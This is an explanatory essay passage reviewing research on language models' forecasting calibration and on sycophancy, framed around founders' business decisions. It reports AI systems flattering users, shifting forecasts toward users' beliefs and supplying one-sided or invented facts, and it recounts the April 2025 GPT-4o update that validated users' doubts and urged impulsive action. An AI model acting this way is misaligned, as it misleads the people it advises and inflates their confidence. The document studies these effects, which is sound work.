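A few extra percentage points of overconfidence can change a decision. The $100,000 venture in the earlier example breaks even at a one-in-three chance of success. If a founder's true chance is 25% and she overestimates it by 4 points, her estimate is 29% and she would stop. If she overestimates it by 12 points, her estimate is 37% and she would go ahead, losing $25,000 on average. In a formal model by Sun and colleagues, the harm from overconfidence can outweigh the benefit of better answers when people invest more because they feel more certain.

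*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, as people tend to be.

One of the six sets varied the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Given a person's sex and an age they had already reached, a model had to guess the age at which they would die and estimate the chance that its guess was within a set number of years. The researchers calculated the true chance from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34%, but the true chance was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average stated confidence was 81%, and the true chance was 92%.

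Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on this set. They averaged 53.5% confidence with a true chance of 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% confidence with a true chance of 52.8%. The best AI forecasters of late 2026 are probably well calibrated on forecasting tournament questions, because poor calibration would worsen their Brier scores. But a new venture's sales are hard to predict, and these results suggest that a model is most likely to be overconfident on hard questions. A founder could check her assistant's calibration by saving the sales ranges it predicts and counting how often they contain her actual sales.

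### Asking a model for base rates and doubts

Users might try to correct an overconfident assistant with techniques that researchers have tried on people. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 questions about events in late 2024. A plain prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the others added to or changed it. The table shows the change in Brier score compared with the plain prompt. Lower scores are better, and the models' averages were between 0.21 and 0.23.

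| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Say how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases | −0.019 | Yes |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.016 | Yes |
| Do a premortem | −0.013 | No |
| Be careful of overconfidence | −0.004 | No |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.025 | Yes |

These figures come from the simpler of the researchers' two planned analyses, with a correction for the number of prompts. In their main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, no prompt significantly improved accuracy, but the Bayesian reasoning prompt still reduced it. In a second study, they combined the more promising prompts and added two reasoning models, but none of the combinations clearly helped.

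The prompt about Bayesian reasoning may have failed because it made the models' forecasts too extreme. They were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 points for the plain prompt. Bayes' rule gives a bad answer if whoever applies it overstates the strength of the evidence. If an assistant tells a founder that signed orders double her odds of success, she has reason to ask where the factor of two comes from.

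Instructions seem to worsen a model's forecasts more easily than they improve them. The flawed assistant's instructions produced a forecast of migrant arrivals that was 471% too high. A capable model may already use base rates, so asking for them may add little. A founder may still want to ask so that she can check which businesses the assistant counted as comparable.

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) tried the simpler method of asking ChatGPT "could you be wrong?" after it had answered. In one example, ChatGPT first gave only supporting evidence for the finding that people choose less readily when they have too many options. After the follow-up question, it added that the finding was controversial. (A review of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero.) The question can therefore bring out information that the first answer left out. But Hills gave examples rather than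 measuring accuracy, and all the first answers had something wrong with them. A founder who asks the same question about a sound forecast will probably get a list of doubts too.

### Forecasts about new ventures

Few forecasting questions in these tests concern small businesses. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) comes closer, with forecasts about 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays toward new products. The researchers collected the forecasts in the fall of 2025, before anyone knew how much the projects would raise, so the models could not have learned the results in training.

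For each project, the forecasters read a summary of about 500 words that left out the project's name and the amount it had raised so far. Nineteen AI models compared every pair of projects and predicted which would raise more. A group of 346 people with management experience split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects without using AI or the internet.

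| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best AI model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Twelve of the 19 models did better than the best investor. The gap between Gemini and that investor narrowly missed statistical significance, and with only 30 projects, luck affected the order. For instance, a small version of Google's Gemma model beat one three times its size. The best models' lead over the managers is much clearer.

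The comparison may have favored the AI models, because GPT-5 wrote the summaries and people could not see the pictures or meet the founders, which an investor might normally do. The amount a project raises on Kickstarter also differs from its profit, since some projects that raise a lot of money cost even more to deliver.

Still, the whole gain in the earlier example of 100 founders came from telling stronger ventures from weaker ones. A ranking alone is not enough for a decision, however. An assistant might correctly judge that a café will do better than 80% of new cafés, but the owner also needs to know whether cafés at that level make money. A founder describing her own venture may also leave out weaknesses that a neutral summary would include, and a sycophantic assistant may not ask about them.

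An AI model that forecasts well may not help its users forecast well. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* describes an experiment in which 348 participants evaluated two startups and chose the one they expected to be more successful. Some could use an AI model, and some had limited time. Using AI changed which factors people considered but did not significantly change how well they predicted success. It also gave them more information than they could handle and made their analysis feel less like their own.

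A choice between two startups is a weak measure of any one person's skill, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The participants may also have asked the AI for ideas rather than a forecast. If it gave them a long list of things to consider, they still had the hard task of deciding how much each one mattered.

Even people who ask for a forecast may lose some of its value by mixing it with their own. Csaszar and colleagues found that combining human and AI judgments did not beat the best model alone. One possible reason is that a simple average is less accurate than the assistant's forecast when the person's average squared error is more than three times the assistant's and their errors are unrelated. In 2023, a typical user could gain by averaging her forecast with a poor assistant's. With a much better assistant, she should give her own forecast less weight, unless she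 knows something the assistant doesn't.

A founder often knows relevant facts that the assistant doesn't. She could write down her own forecast first, then give the assistant the facts but not her number, so that it can't simply agree with her. If her forecast is higher because a dozen customers have signed orders, she can add that fact and ask again. If she can't name a fact that explains the difference, she has good reason to move her forecast toward the assistant's.

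## Assistants that affirm the user

A founder gains by moving her forecast toward an assistant's only if the assistant formed its forecast independently of hers. Many assistants instead lean toward what their users seem to believe. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an MIT project that distinguishes two forms of this tendency. In numerical sycophancy, the assistant shifts its answer toward the user's belief. In verbal sycophancy, it flatters or reassures the user, but its answer can still be accurate.

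Suppose a café owner gives an assistant her accounts and says she expects $40,000 in sales next month, and the assistant forecasts $34,000. If she gives it the same accounts but says she expects $20,000, it forecasts $26,000. Lowering her estimate by $20,000 lowers the forecast by $8,000. Some of that change may be reasonable, because an owner's expectation can reflect things her accounts leave out. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite research that defines sycophancy as moving further toward the user's belief than Bayes' rule justifies.

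### Training on approval

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, which makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to agree even when the user is wrong. Batista and Griffiths mention other possible causes, such as a model treating a user's hypothesis as a request for supporting examples, or continuing the user's story in whatever way fits it best. Nobody yet knows how much each cause contributes.

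On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that accidentally made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. LaMontagne writes that if a user asked about a risky business idea, the model found a way to say the user was right. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

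In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) quotes a more specific explanation: OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, change its training and test more thoroughly. But Raphaël Raux, one of the MIT researchers, told LaMontagne in 2026 that developers disclose little about how they adjust sycophancy in leading models or whether the adjustments help. His team is still measuring sycophancy.

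### How often assistants affirm

Estimates of sycophancy depend on how researchers measure it. Batista and Griffiths cite a study of mathematical and medical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58% of cases but switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 15%. In another study, when users stated a wrong answer as their own opinion, models agreed 64% of the time on average.

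Those questions had correct answers. Someone asking whether she treated her business partner fairly has no answer key, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 AI models with human advisers. Their 2025 preprint, which has the same title, explains the measure:

endorsement rate = answers that affirm the user's action ÷ answers that clearly affirm it or clearly don't

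On general requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, while the models did so about 86% of the time on average, a difference of 47 percentage points. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero, but the models affirmed 51% of these writers.

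The two gaps, 47 and 51, average 49, which seems to be the source of the study's best-known result, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a chatbot as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user, which would mean that chatbots affirmed users in only about 58% of the general requests. If the figure is in percentage points, as it appears to be, the models affirmed people more than twice as often as humans did.

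The human advisers were newspaper-style columnists and the writers of popular Reddit comments, who may be blunter than a friend. Most of the models' answers took no clear side, so a typical model's rate for general advice is based on about 885 of 3,027 answers.

An assistant that affirms too often can still be somewhat informative. In the earlier example, 39 of 100 founders had ventures worth pursuing. Suppose an assistant approves of 90% of the good ventures and, as with the Reddit posts, 51% of the bad ones. It would approve of about 35 good ventures and 31 bad ones, so a venture it approves of has a 53% chance of being good, up from 39%. If it criticizes the venture, the chance falls to about 12%. A founder should therefore pay more attention to its criticism than to its praise.

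### After one conversation

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants read about a conflict and then a response that either affirmed the person in the story or agreed with the Reddit users that the person was wrong. In another, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had modified to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the sycophantic version, on a scale from 1 to 7.

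| | Read about a conflict | Discussed their own |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they (or the person in the story) were right | Up 2.04 | Up 1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | Down 1.45 | Down 0.49 |

These experiments compared affirming advice with non-affirming advice, so they can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation making people surer and how much came from criticism making them less sure. They also measured what people said they would do, not whether they actually apologized.

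People rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. If developers train on such ratings, they will make their models more sycophantic. Users also had trouble recognizing sycophancy, and rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). The models rarely told users outright that they were right, and usually affirmed them in neutral, academic language. When one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model called this unconventional but apparently sincere.

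Talking to a chatbot can also make people more certain of their political views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the groups. In the first experiment, three groups discussed gun control, one with an ordinary chatbot, one with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, and one with a chatbot instructed to challenge them. A fourth group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and health care.

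The affirming chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while the challenging ones made them less extreme and less certain. Because the chatbots had special instructions, these results do not show how much an ordinary chatbot changes people's views. There is also no correct opinion on gun control to check anyone's certainty against.

The affirming chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is better evidence of overconfidence, because a short chat about politics does not make anyone more intelligent. People who rate themselves higher afterward have moved toward overplacement.

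In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues had some affirming chatbots give facts that supported the person's view and others only validate it. One-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme and certain, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. A founder who tells her assistant to stop complimenting her may therefore enjoy the conversation less while still getting the one-sided facts that make her too sure. She would do better to ask for the facts on both sides.

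Challenging users has a drawback too. People preferred the affirming chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased. A founder might dismiss a critical assistant's good advice, or switch to an assistant that agrees with her.

### Examples chosen to fit a belief

Batista and Griffiths show with a mathematical model that one-sided facts can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose the owner of an online shop wants to know why customers don't come back. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the main reason is her prices and a 40% chance that it is slow delivery. Three in four complaints should be about whichever problem is the main reason, and the rest about the other.

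She tells an assistant that she suspects her prices and asks for some typical complaints. A sycophantic assistant gives her examples that would be typical if she were right, so three out of four are about price. She takes them for fresh evidence. Each complaint about price triples the odds that she is right, and each complaint about delivery divides them by three:

odds that prices are to blame = (60 ÷ 40) × 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3 = 13.5, or a probability of 93%

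Suppose the problem is actually delivery. Four real complaints would typically have included three about delivery, and the same calculation would have lowered her belief that prices are the problem to 14%. She applies Bayes' rule correctly in both cases, but she wrongly assumes that the assistant's examples reflect the actual mix of complaints, when the assistant based them on her hypothesis.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such examples do not move a group closer to the truth on average. Suppose 100 owners each believe there is a 60% chance that prices are the problem, and 60 of them tell the assistant they suspect prices while 40 say delivery. Each receives one example that fits what she said. On average, 55 owners see a complaint about price and raise their belief in prices to 82%, while 45 see one about delivery and lower it to 33%. The average belief is still 60%, though nearly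 every owner feels she has learned something.

This result assumes that the chance of someone stating a hypothesis equals their confidence in it. If all 100 owners instead named prices, the more likely explanation, the average would rise to about 70% regardless of which explanation was true.

To test the model, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, people guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Everyone was supposed to see only sequences that followed the true rule.

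| Chatbot | Example shown to someone who guessed "increases by 2" | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | Its own choice | 5.9% | Up 5.4 |
| Instructed to confirm the guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% | Up 9.5 |
| Instructed to contradict the guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% | Down 20.6 |
| Random even numbers | Taken from a fixed list | 29.5% | Down 56.8 |

A fifth chatbot praised people's thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of its users found the rule.

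The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people with the ordinary chatbot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that contradicting people helps them find the rule is weaker. The difference between the confirming and contradicting chatbots was not statistically significant, and the difference between the ordinary and contradicting chatbots was barely significant.

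The random sequences also seem to have discouraged some people. About 16% of those who saw them did not give a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who used the confirming chatbot. The task took about five minutes and paid everyone $1.10 whether or not they found the rule, so they had little to lose by quitting. Still, some founders might also stop using an assistant that showed them evidence that challenged their beliefs.

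### When the conversation goes on

A user who becomes surer of her view may also state it more often, which gives a sycophantic assistant more chances to support it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain cases like that of Allan Brooks, who became convinced during long conversations with a chatbot that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

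In the simulation, a user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, choosing each claim with the probability she currently assigns to it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim. An impartial chatbot tells her one of them at random, while a sycophantic one tells her whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, and can make it up. She updates her beliefs using Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

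Each fact changes her odds by a factor of only 1.5, but once she has heard 12 more facts for the false claim than for the true one, she is 99% sure that the false claim is true. In simulated conversations, this almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time when every reply was sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

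Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced the problem but did not remove it. Suppose the user states the false claim. The chance that at least one of the two real facts supports it is:

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%

A sycophantic chatbot can therefore give the user a true fact that supports the false claim nearly two-thirds of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one. An assistant could mislead a founder in this way by citing accurate market reports, without saying anything false.

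Warning users also helped only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and who estimated how often it was. These users were misled much less. They quickly detected a chatbot that nearly always agreed with them, but one that was sycophantic up to half the time still misled some of them. Selectively presented facts misled these users more often than invented ones, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

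The simulation included no real people, and its simulated users got information about the question only from the chatbot. A business owner who is wrong about her prices also sees monthly sales figures, which can correct her. A founder who has not launched has fewer such corrections, so the model fits her better, especially if she discusses her idea with an assistant rather than with customers.

### Students who blamed themselves

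Bo and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's sycophancy affects how well people do a practical task. They asked 24 undergraduates to debug two machine-learning programs, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. Before using each chatbot, students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program. If a student was mistaken, the highly sycophantic chatbot usually went along with the mistake, while the less sycophantic one usually corrected it.

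Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not statistically different from no improvement. Students asked both chatbots about the same number of mistaken questions and relied on both about equally often. They did worse with the sycophantic chatbot because it led them to fix things that weren't broken. One student spent several rounds trying to get a useless piece of code to run after the chatbot had approved the idea behind it.

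Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other. They rated the two as about equally helpful and reliable, but said the less sycophantic one gave them more alternative ideas. Unlike the business owners in Utah, who blamed outside events for their own errors, one student attributed a poor result with the sycophantic chatbot to having asked it bad questions.

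A less sycophantic assistant could probably do less for a founder than the experiment suggests. Part of the chatbot system had the solutions and used them to spot students' mistakes. Nobody has the solutions to a new venture, so an assistant that lacks evidence can wrongly contradict a founder. Students may also ignore a correct objection, as one did after the less sycophantic chatbot pointed out a fault in the program.

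In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved alike when students asked open-ended questions, such as what was wrong with the code, because these questions revealed little about what the students believed. A founder can likewise ask what usually determines whether a meal-delivery service survives, without first explaining why she thinks hers will.

### Founders and their prompts

*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 112 articles and concluded that generative AI may make entrepreneurs overconfident. It describes a loop in which a founder's beliefs shape her prompts and the answers strengthen her beliefs. For example, a founder who asks why her sleep app for college students will succeed is likely to get a list of reasons.

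Much of the evidence Lu and colleagues cite for this does not come from founders. It includes the experiments by Cheng and Bo and their colleagues, and research on how people who use AI judge their own abilities. Lu and colleagues also cite studies in which entrepreneurs who used AI were more confident in their ability to start a business. That confidence may be justified if AI makes the work easier, and confident people may also be quicker to adopt AI.

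The most direct evidence comes from a single startup building a tool to help job seekers present themselves. In *Artificial intelligence and new venture creation*, D’Angelo, Cavallo and colleagues (2026) interviewed its two founders and four outside advisers. One founder saw a risk of steering conversations with AI toward existing beliefs, and said these beliefs were hard to spot. An adviser said an entrepreneur at the company had brought biases into conversations with AI-simulated customers.

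Lu and colleagues cite this as a finding that AI reinforced the founders' assumptions. D'Angelo and colleagues wrote more cautiously that an AI's responses "may inadvertently reinforce" a founder's hypotheses, and they did not measure the founders' confidence or compare them with founders who worked without AI.

Researchers have found that people become surer about quarrels, politics and number sequences after talking to an affirming chatbot. These results suggest, but don't show, that such a chatbot would also raise a founder's sales forecast or lead her to borrow more. The managers in the Nvidia study did make more optimistic financial forecasts after consulting ChatGPT, but it may not have been agreeing with them. The effect is plausible because a founder usually wants her idea to be good and can't easily check the chatbot's answer. But she is also risking her own money, so she may look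 harder for problems than someone in a five-minute experiment.

Sycophancy could also discourage founders, because a sycophantic assistant will agree with their doubts. A founder with a good venture may be too pessimistic, like many of the French founders in Hebert's study. If she asks whether her idea is too risky, the assistant may give her reasons to drop it.

The founders in D'Angelo and colleagues' study tried to keep their own views out of the conversation by having an AI interviewer question the simulated customers, following published advice on avoiding leading questions. This may well have made the questions more neutral, but the answers still came from an AI model. If the founders' description of a typical customer already included their assumptions, the simulated customers could have repeated them however neutral the questions were. The founders had also interviewed real job seekers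 about the problem they hoped to solve, and real customers can give answers that don't come from a prompt.

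## Choices made with and without AI advice

Experiments on sycophancy usually compare an agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one. But a founder deciding whether to consult an assistant at all needs to compare the decision she would make with its advice to the one she would make alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared choices made with and without AI advice across 1,510 American adults and 30 tasks that economists use to study decisions. In one task, people split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. In another, they chose how many tedious counting jobs to do for 25 cents each. Other tasks involved sharing money with a stranger, deciding how much to produce without knowing demand, and forecasting a company's earnings.

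Each person did about ten randomly chosen tasks. After reading about a task, they said which way they were leaning, such as toward savings or toward the fund. In a third of the tasks, they then decided alone. In the rest, they first chatted for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The person's opening message, which most people sent without editing, mentioned which way they were leaning.

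Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favored the person's leaning than one that didn't, and 62% of the arguments it gave were favorable. If people had taken these arguments at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this as:

change in the gap = effect of chatting on people leaning up − effect on people leaning down

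The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning toward the higher choice, such as more money in the fund, by 0.11 standard deviations and raised the choices of people leaning toward the lower one by 0.10. This shrank the gap between the two groups by about 0.22, roughly a fifth of the 1.03 gap among people who decided alone. The estimated gap was smaller with the chatbot in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the evidence for any single task was often weak.

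One conversation shows how an agreeable chatbot can do this. A participant was deciding how much of $3 to put into a fund that would grow by 20% and then be split equally among three people, and was leaning toward contributing little. The chatbot sympathized and pointed out that each dollar contributed would bring the participant back only 40 cents. But when asked, it also calculated that each person would end up with $3.60 if everyone put in $3. The participant contributed $1.61.

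The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely than the ordinary one to raise an argument that favored the person's leaning. People who used it ended up about as far apart as people who decided alone, so the extra sycophancy removed the effect of the ordinary chatbot's advice but did not push people further toward their leanings.

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would move people's choices further apart. Only 10% predicted that choices would move closer together by as much as they did. Conlon and Schwardmann asked about sycophancy just before asking for this prediction, which may have made the experts expect more harm from it.

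Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind leading products in September 2026. All of them gave more favorable than unfavorable arguments. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy had not clearly risen or fallen since 2024. The comparison covers only each model's first reply, not long conversations like those Chandra and colleagues simulated.

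### How sycophantic advice can still correct people

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people extract useful information from the advice and discount the flattery. Take the assistant that forecasts $34,000 in sales for a café owner who expects $40,000, and $26,000 for the same café if its owner expects $20,000. Suppose its honest estimate is $30,000 and it moves this by $4,000 to please the owner. An owner who knows about the $4,000 can work back to $30,000 in either case. If she gives that figure the same weight as her own, she ends up at $35,000 or $25,000, so the gap between the hopeful owner and the gloomy one falls from $20,000 to $10,000. In general:

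change in the gap = weight on the advice × (2 × slant that users don't expect − original gap)

If the owners take the forecasts at face value, the whole $4,000 slant is unexpected. The gap then changes by 0.5 × ($8,000 − $20,000), or −$6,000, and the owners end up at $37,000 and $23,000. They are still closer together than before the advice. They would move apart only if the unexpected slant were more than $10,000.

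People's choices could therefore have moved closer together even if nobody discounted the flattery. Choices moved closer by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among those who used it less, which is the best evidence that people did discount it. Frequent users may have learned to discount flattery, but they may also trust AI more or ask it better questions.

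The evidence that people used the information is also indirect. Choices moved closer together when the chatbot gave more facts and more opposing arguments, but Conlon and Schwardmann did not randomly assign how many it gave. People who used the chatbot had three more minutes to think than people who decided alone. The extra time probably doesn't explain the result, because longer chats did not bring choices closer together.

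Making people's choices more similar doesn't always improve them. Someone who hates risk and someone who enjoys it should split $1,000 differently. A founder with a dozen real orders and a founder whose orders come from friends should also make different decisions about their ventures. Advice that moved both toward the middle could make the one with real orders too cautious.

### Whether confidence outran accuracy

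Seven of the 30 tasks had correct answers, so they show whether the advice improved people's decisions. In the forecasting task, a company's earnings had grown from $50,000 to $75,000. Participants knew that the next change would be 20% of the last one plus 80% of a market trend of $5,000:

next year's earnings = $75,000 + 0.2 × $25,000 + 0.8 × $5,000 = $84,000

Across the seven tasks, chatting with the ordinary chatbot reduced people's average error by 0.12 standard deviations. It also raised their certainty in their answers by 0.14 to 0.16 standard deviations. People who become more accurate should also become more certain, and because the two changes are in different units, comparing their sizes can't show whether people became more overconfident.

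For example, suppose people are 40% certain that their answers are close enough and are right 30% of the time. After advice, they are 50% certain. If they are now right 45% of the time, their overconfidence has fallen from 10 percentage points to 5. If they are right only 32% of the time, it has risen to 18. Researchers would have to compare people's stated certainty with how often they were right to tell these cases apart.

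The more sycophantic chatbot is more concerning. It raised certainty on these tasks by about 0.17 standard deviations, at least as much as the ordinary chatbot did, but it reduced errors by less. The reduction was 0.10 in the simplest analysis and 0.04 after adjusting for differences between people and tasks. The differences between the two chatbots on these tasks could be due to chance. On the other 23 tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot clearly raised certainty more, but those tasks had no correct answers, so the added certainty can't be compared with accuracy.

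Experiments other than Sun and colleagues' show that AI can improve or worsen calibration. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an AI's answers made people more accurate, but adding explanations raised their confidence while their accuracy stayed at about 49%. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were better calibrated than novices without it. Both groups were still far too confident: when they were completely certain, those with AI scored about 45% and those without it about 35%.

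### Direct advice and prompts to reflect

An assistant can recommend an answer or ask questions that help the user find one. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, tested both approaches in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four groups. The first had no AI. The second could consult a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to consult it before answering. The fourth also had to consult the chatbot, but used a version instructed to ask questions and explain common errors without giving answers.

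BIT measured each bias by randomly showing people one of two versions of a scenario and comparing their answers:

- **Sunk costs.** People had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. Some had already paid a nonrefundable $300, and others had paid $30 and owed the rest. The free room was the better choice in both cases.
- **Outcome bias.** A taxi driver took the route that made drivers late 11% of the time, rather than one that made them late 15% of the time. The passenger either caught the flight or missed it, and people chose a route for the next trip.
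- **Anchoring.** People guessed how many babies are born in the United States each day, after saying whether it was more or less than a random number, either 100 or 50,000.
- **Decoy effect.** People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. Some also saw a decoy, which offered print alone for the same price as both together.

The table shows how much the answers differed between the two versions. A bigger difference means a bigger bias.

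| Difference between the two versions | No AI | Direct advice, optional | Direct advice, required | Prompts to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: share keeping the hotel | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: share choosing the worse route | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring: median guess | 24,000 births | 10,000 births | 2,000 births | 20,000 births |
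| Decoy effect: share choosing the cheap subscription | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |

Requiring people to get direct advice from the chatbot greatly reduced three of the biases but tripled the decoy effect. BIT tried the chatbot and found a likely reason. Without the decoy, the chatbot could warn that the expensive combined subscription was a pricing trick, and so favor the cheap one. With the decoy, it could correctly warn that the decoy pushes people toward the combined subscription, but still recommend that subscription as the most logical choice.

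The result on outcome bias matters for discouragement because the advice helped people stick with a good choice that had turned out badly. The driver who missed the flight had chosen the better route and been unlucky, but many people without AI then switched to the worse one. A founder could make the same mistake by dropping a good sales method after one bad month.

The sunk-cost scenario can't show whether advice makes people quit too easily, because a better room was available for free. An assistant that treats every mention of past spending as a reason to stop could give bad advice to an inventor who needs only a little more money to find out whether her product sells.

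Prompts to reflect did not clearly reduce any of these four biases. They had a clearer effect on a moral question about sacrificing one person to save five. People usually approve of diverting a train toward one person more than of pushing someone in front of it. This gap was about 14 points smaller among people who got the prompts. BIT suggests that the prompts led people to notice how similar the two cases are. Their answers were more consistent but not necessarily more correct, since many philosophers think the two cases differ morally.

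Direct advice may have worked better because the chatbot could supply the answer. For example, someone who learns that about 9,900 babies are born each day in the United States no longer needs to guess. But no assistant can look up next year's sales of a product that doesn't exist yet. Direct advice may therefore have less of an advantage when a founder asks about her own customers than it had in this trial.

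The benefits did not carry over to new decisions either. At the end, everyone faced two scenarios without AI, one about gym memberships with a decoy option and one about a cinema ticket they had already paid for. The groups did not differ significantly in either bias. The Stripe owners' gains from looking up their past sales had also faded by the next survey.

### Unequal dropout in the BIT trial

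People who had to use the chatbot often waited several seconds for its answers, and many gave up. In the group without AI, 94% of people finished, compared with 83% of those who could choose whether to use it, 70% of those who had to get direct advice and 65% of those who got reflective prompts.

Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but they may no longer be similar once different numbers of people have left. Suppose that 30 people in every 100 would keep the hotel only if they had already paid $300. If everyone finishes, the sunk-cost gap is 30 points. Now suppose the chatbot changes nobody's mind, but 30 of the 100 people lose patience and leave, and 20 of those are people who fall for sunk costs. Only 10 of the remaining 70 fall for them:

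10 ÷ 70 = 14%

The chatbot would seem to have halved the bias, even though it changed no one's decision. This example is extreme, but impatient people might well rely more on their first impulse. In the trial, the people who finished differed from those who left in age, income and employment. Finishers had similar backgrounds across the four groups, but could still have differed in ways that BIT did not measure. When BIT calculated the results under worst-case assumptions about who had left, some effects shrank greatly or even reversed.

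Dropout is less likely to have distorted the comparison between direct advice and reflective prompts, because those two groups lost similar shares of people. In that comparison, direct advice still did better on sunk costs, outcome bias and anchoring.

### Reflection and doubt

Questions can also leave people less committed to their plans. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations from a trial in which young adults spent four days thinking about their careers. Some talked with an assistant based on GPT-4o, and others answered nearly the same questions in a journal. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, those who used the assistant ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful.

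Despite instructions to challenge people gently and not flatter them, the assistant praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. Nepal and colleagues found no link between the praise and how people fared, but the people whom the assistant pressed most often for a decision ended up with the most doubt. The assistant asked again when people hesitated, while the journal asked only once.

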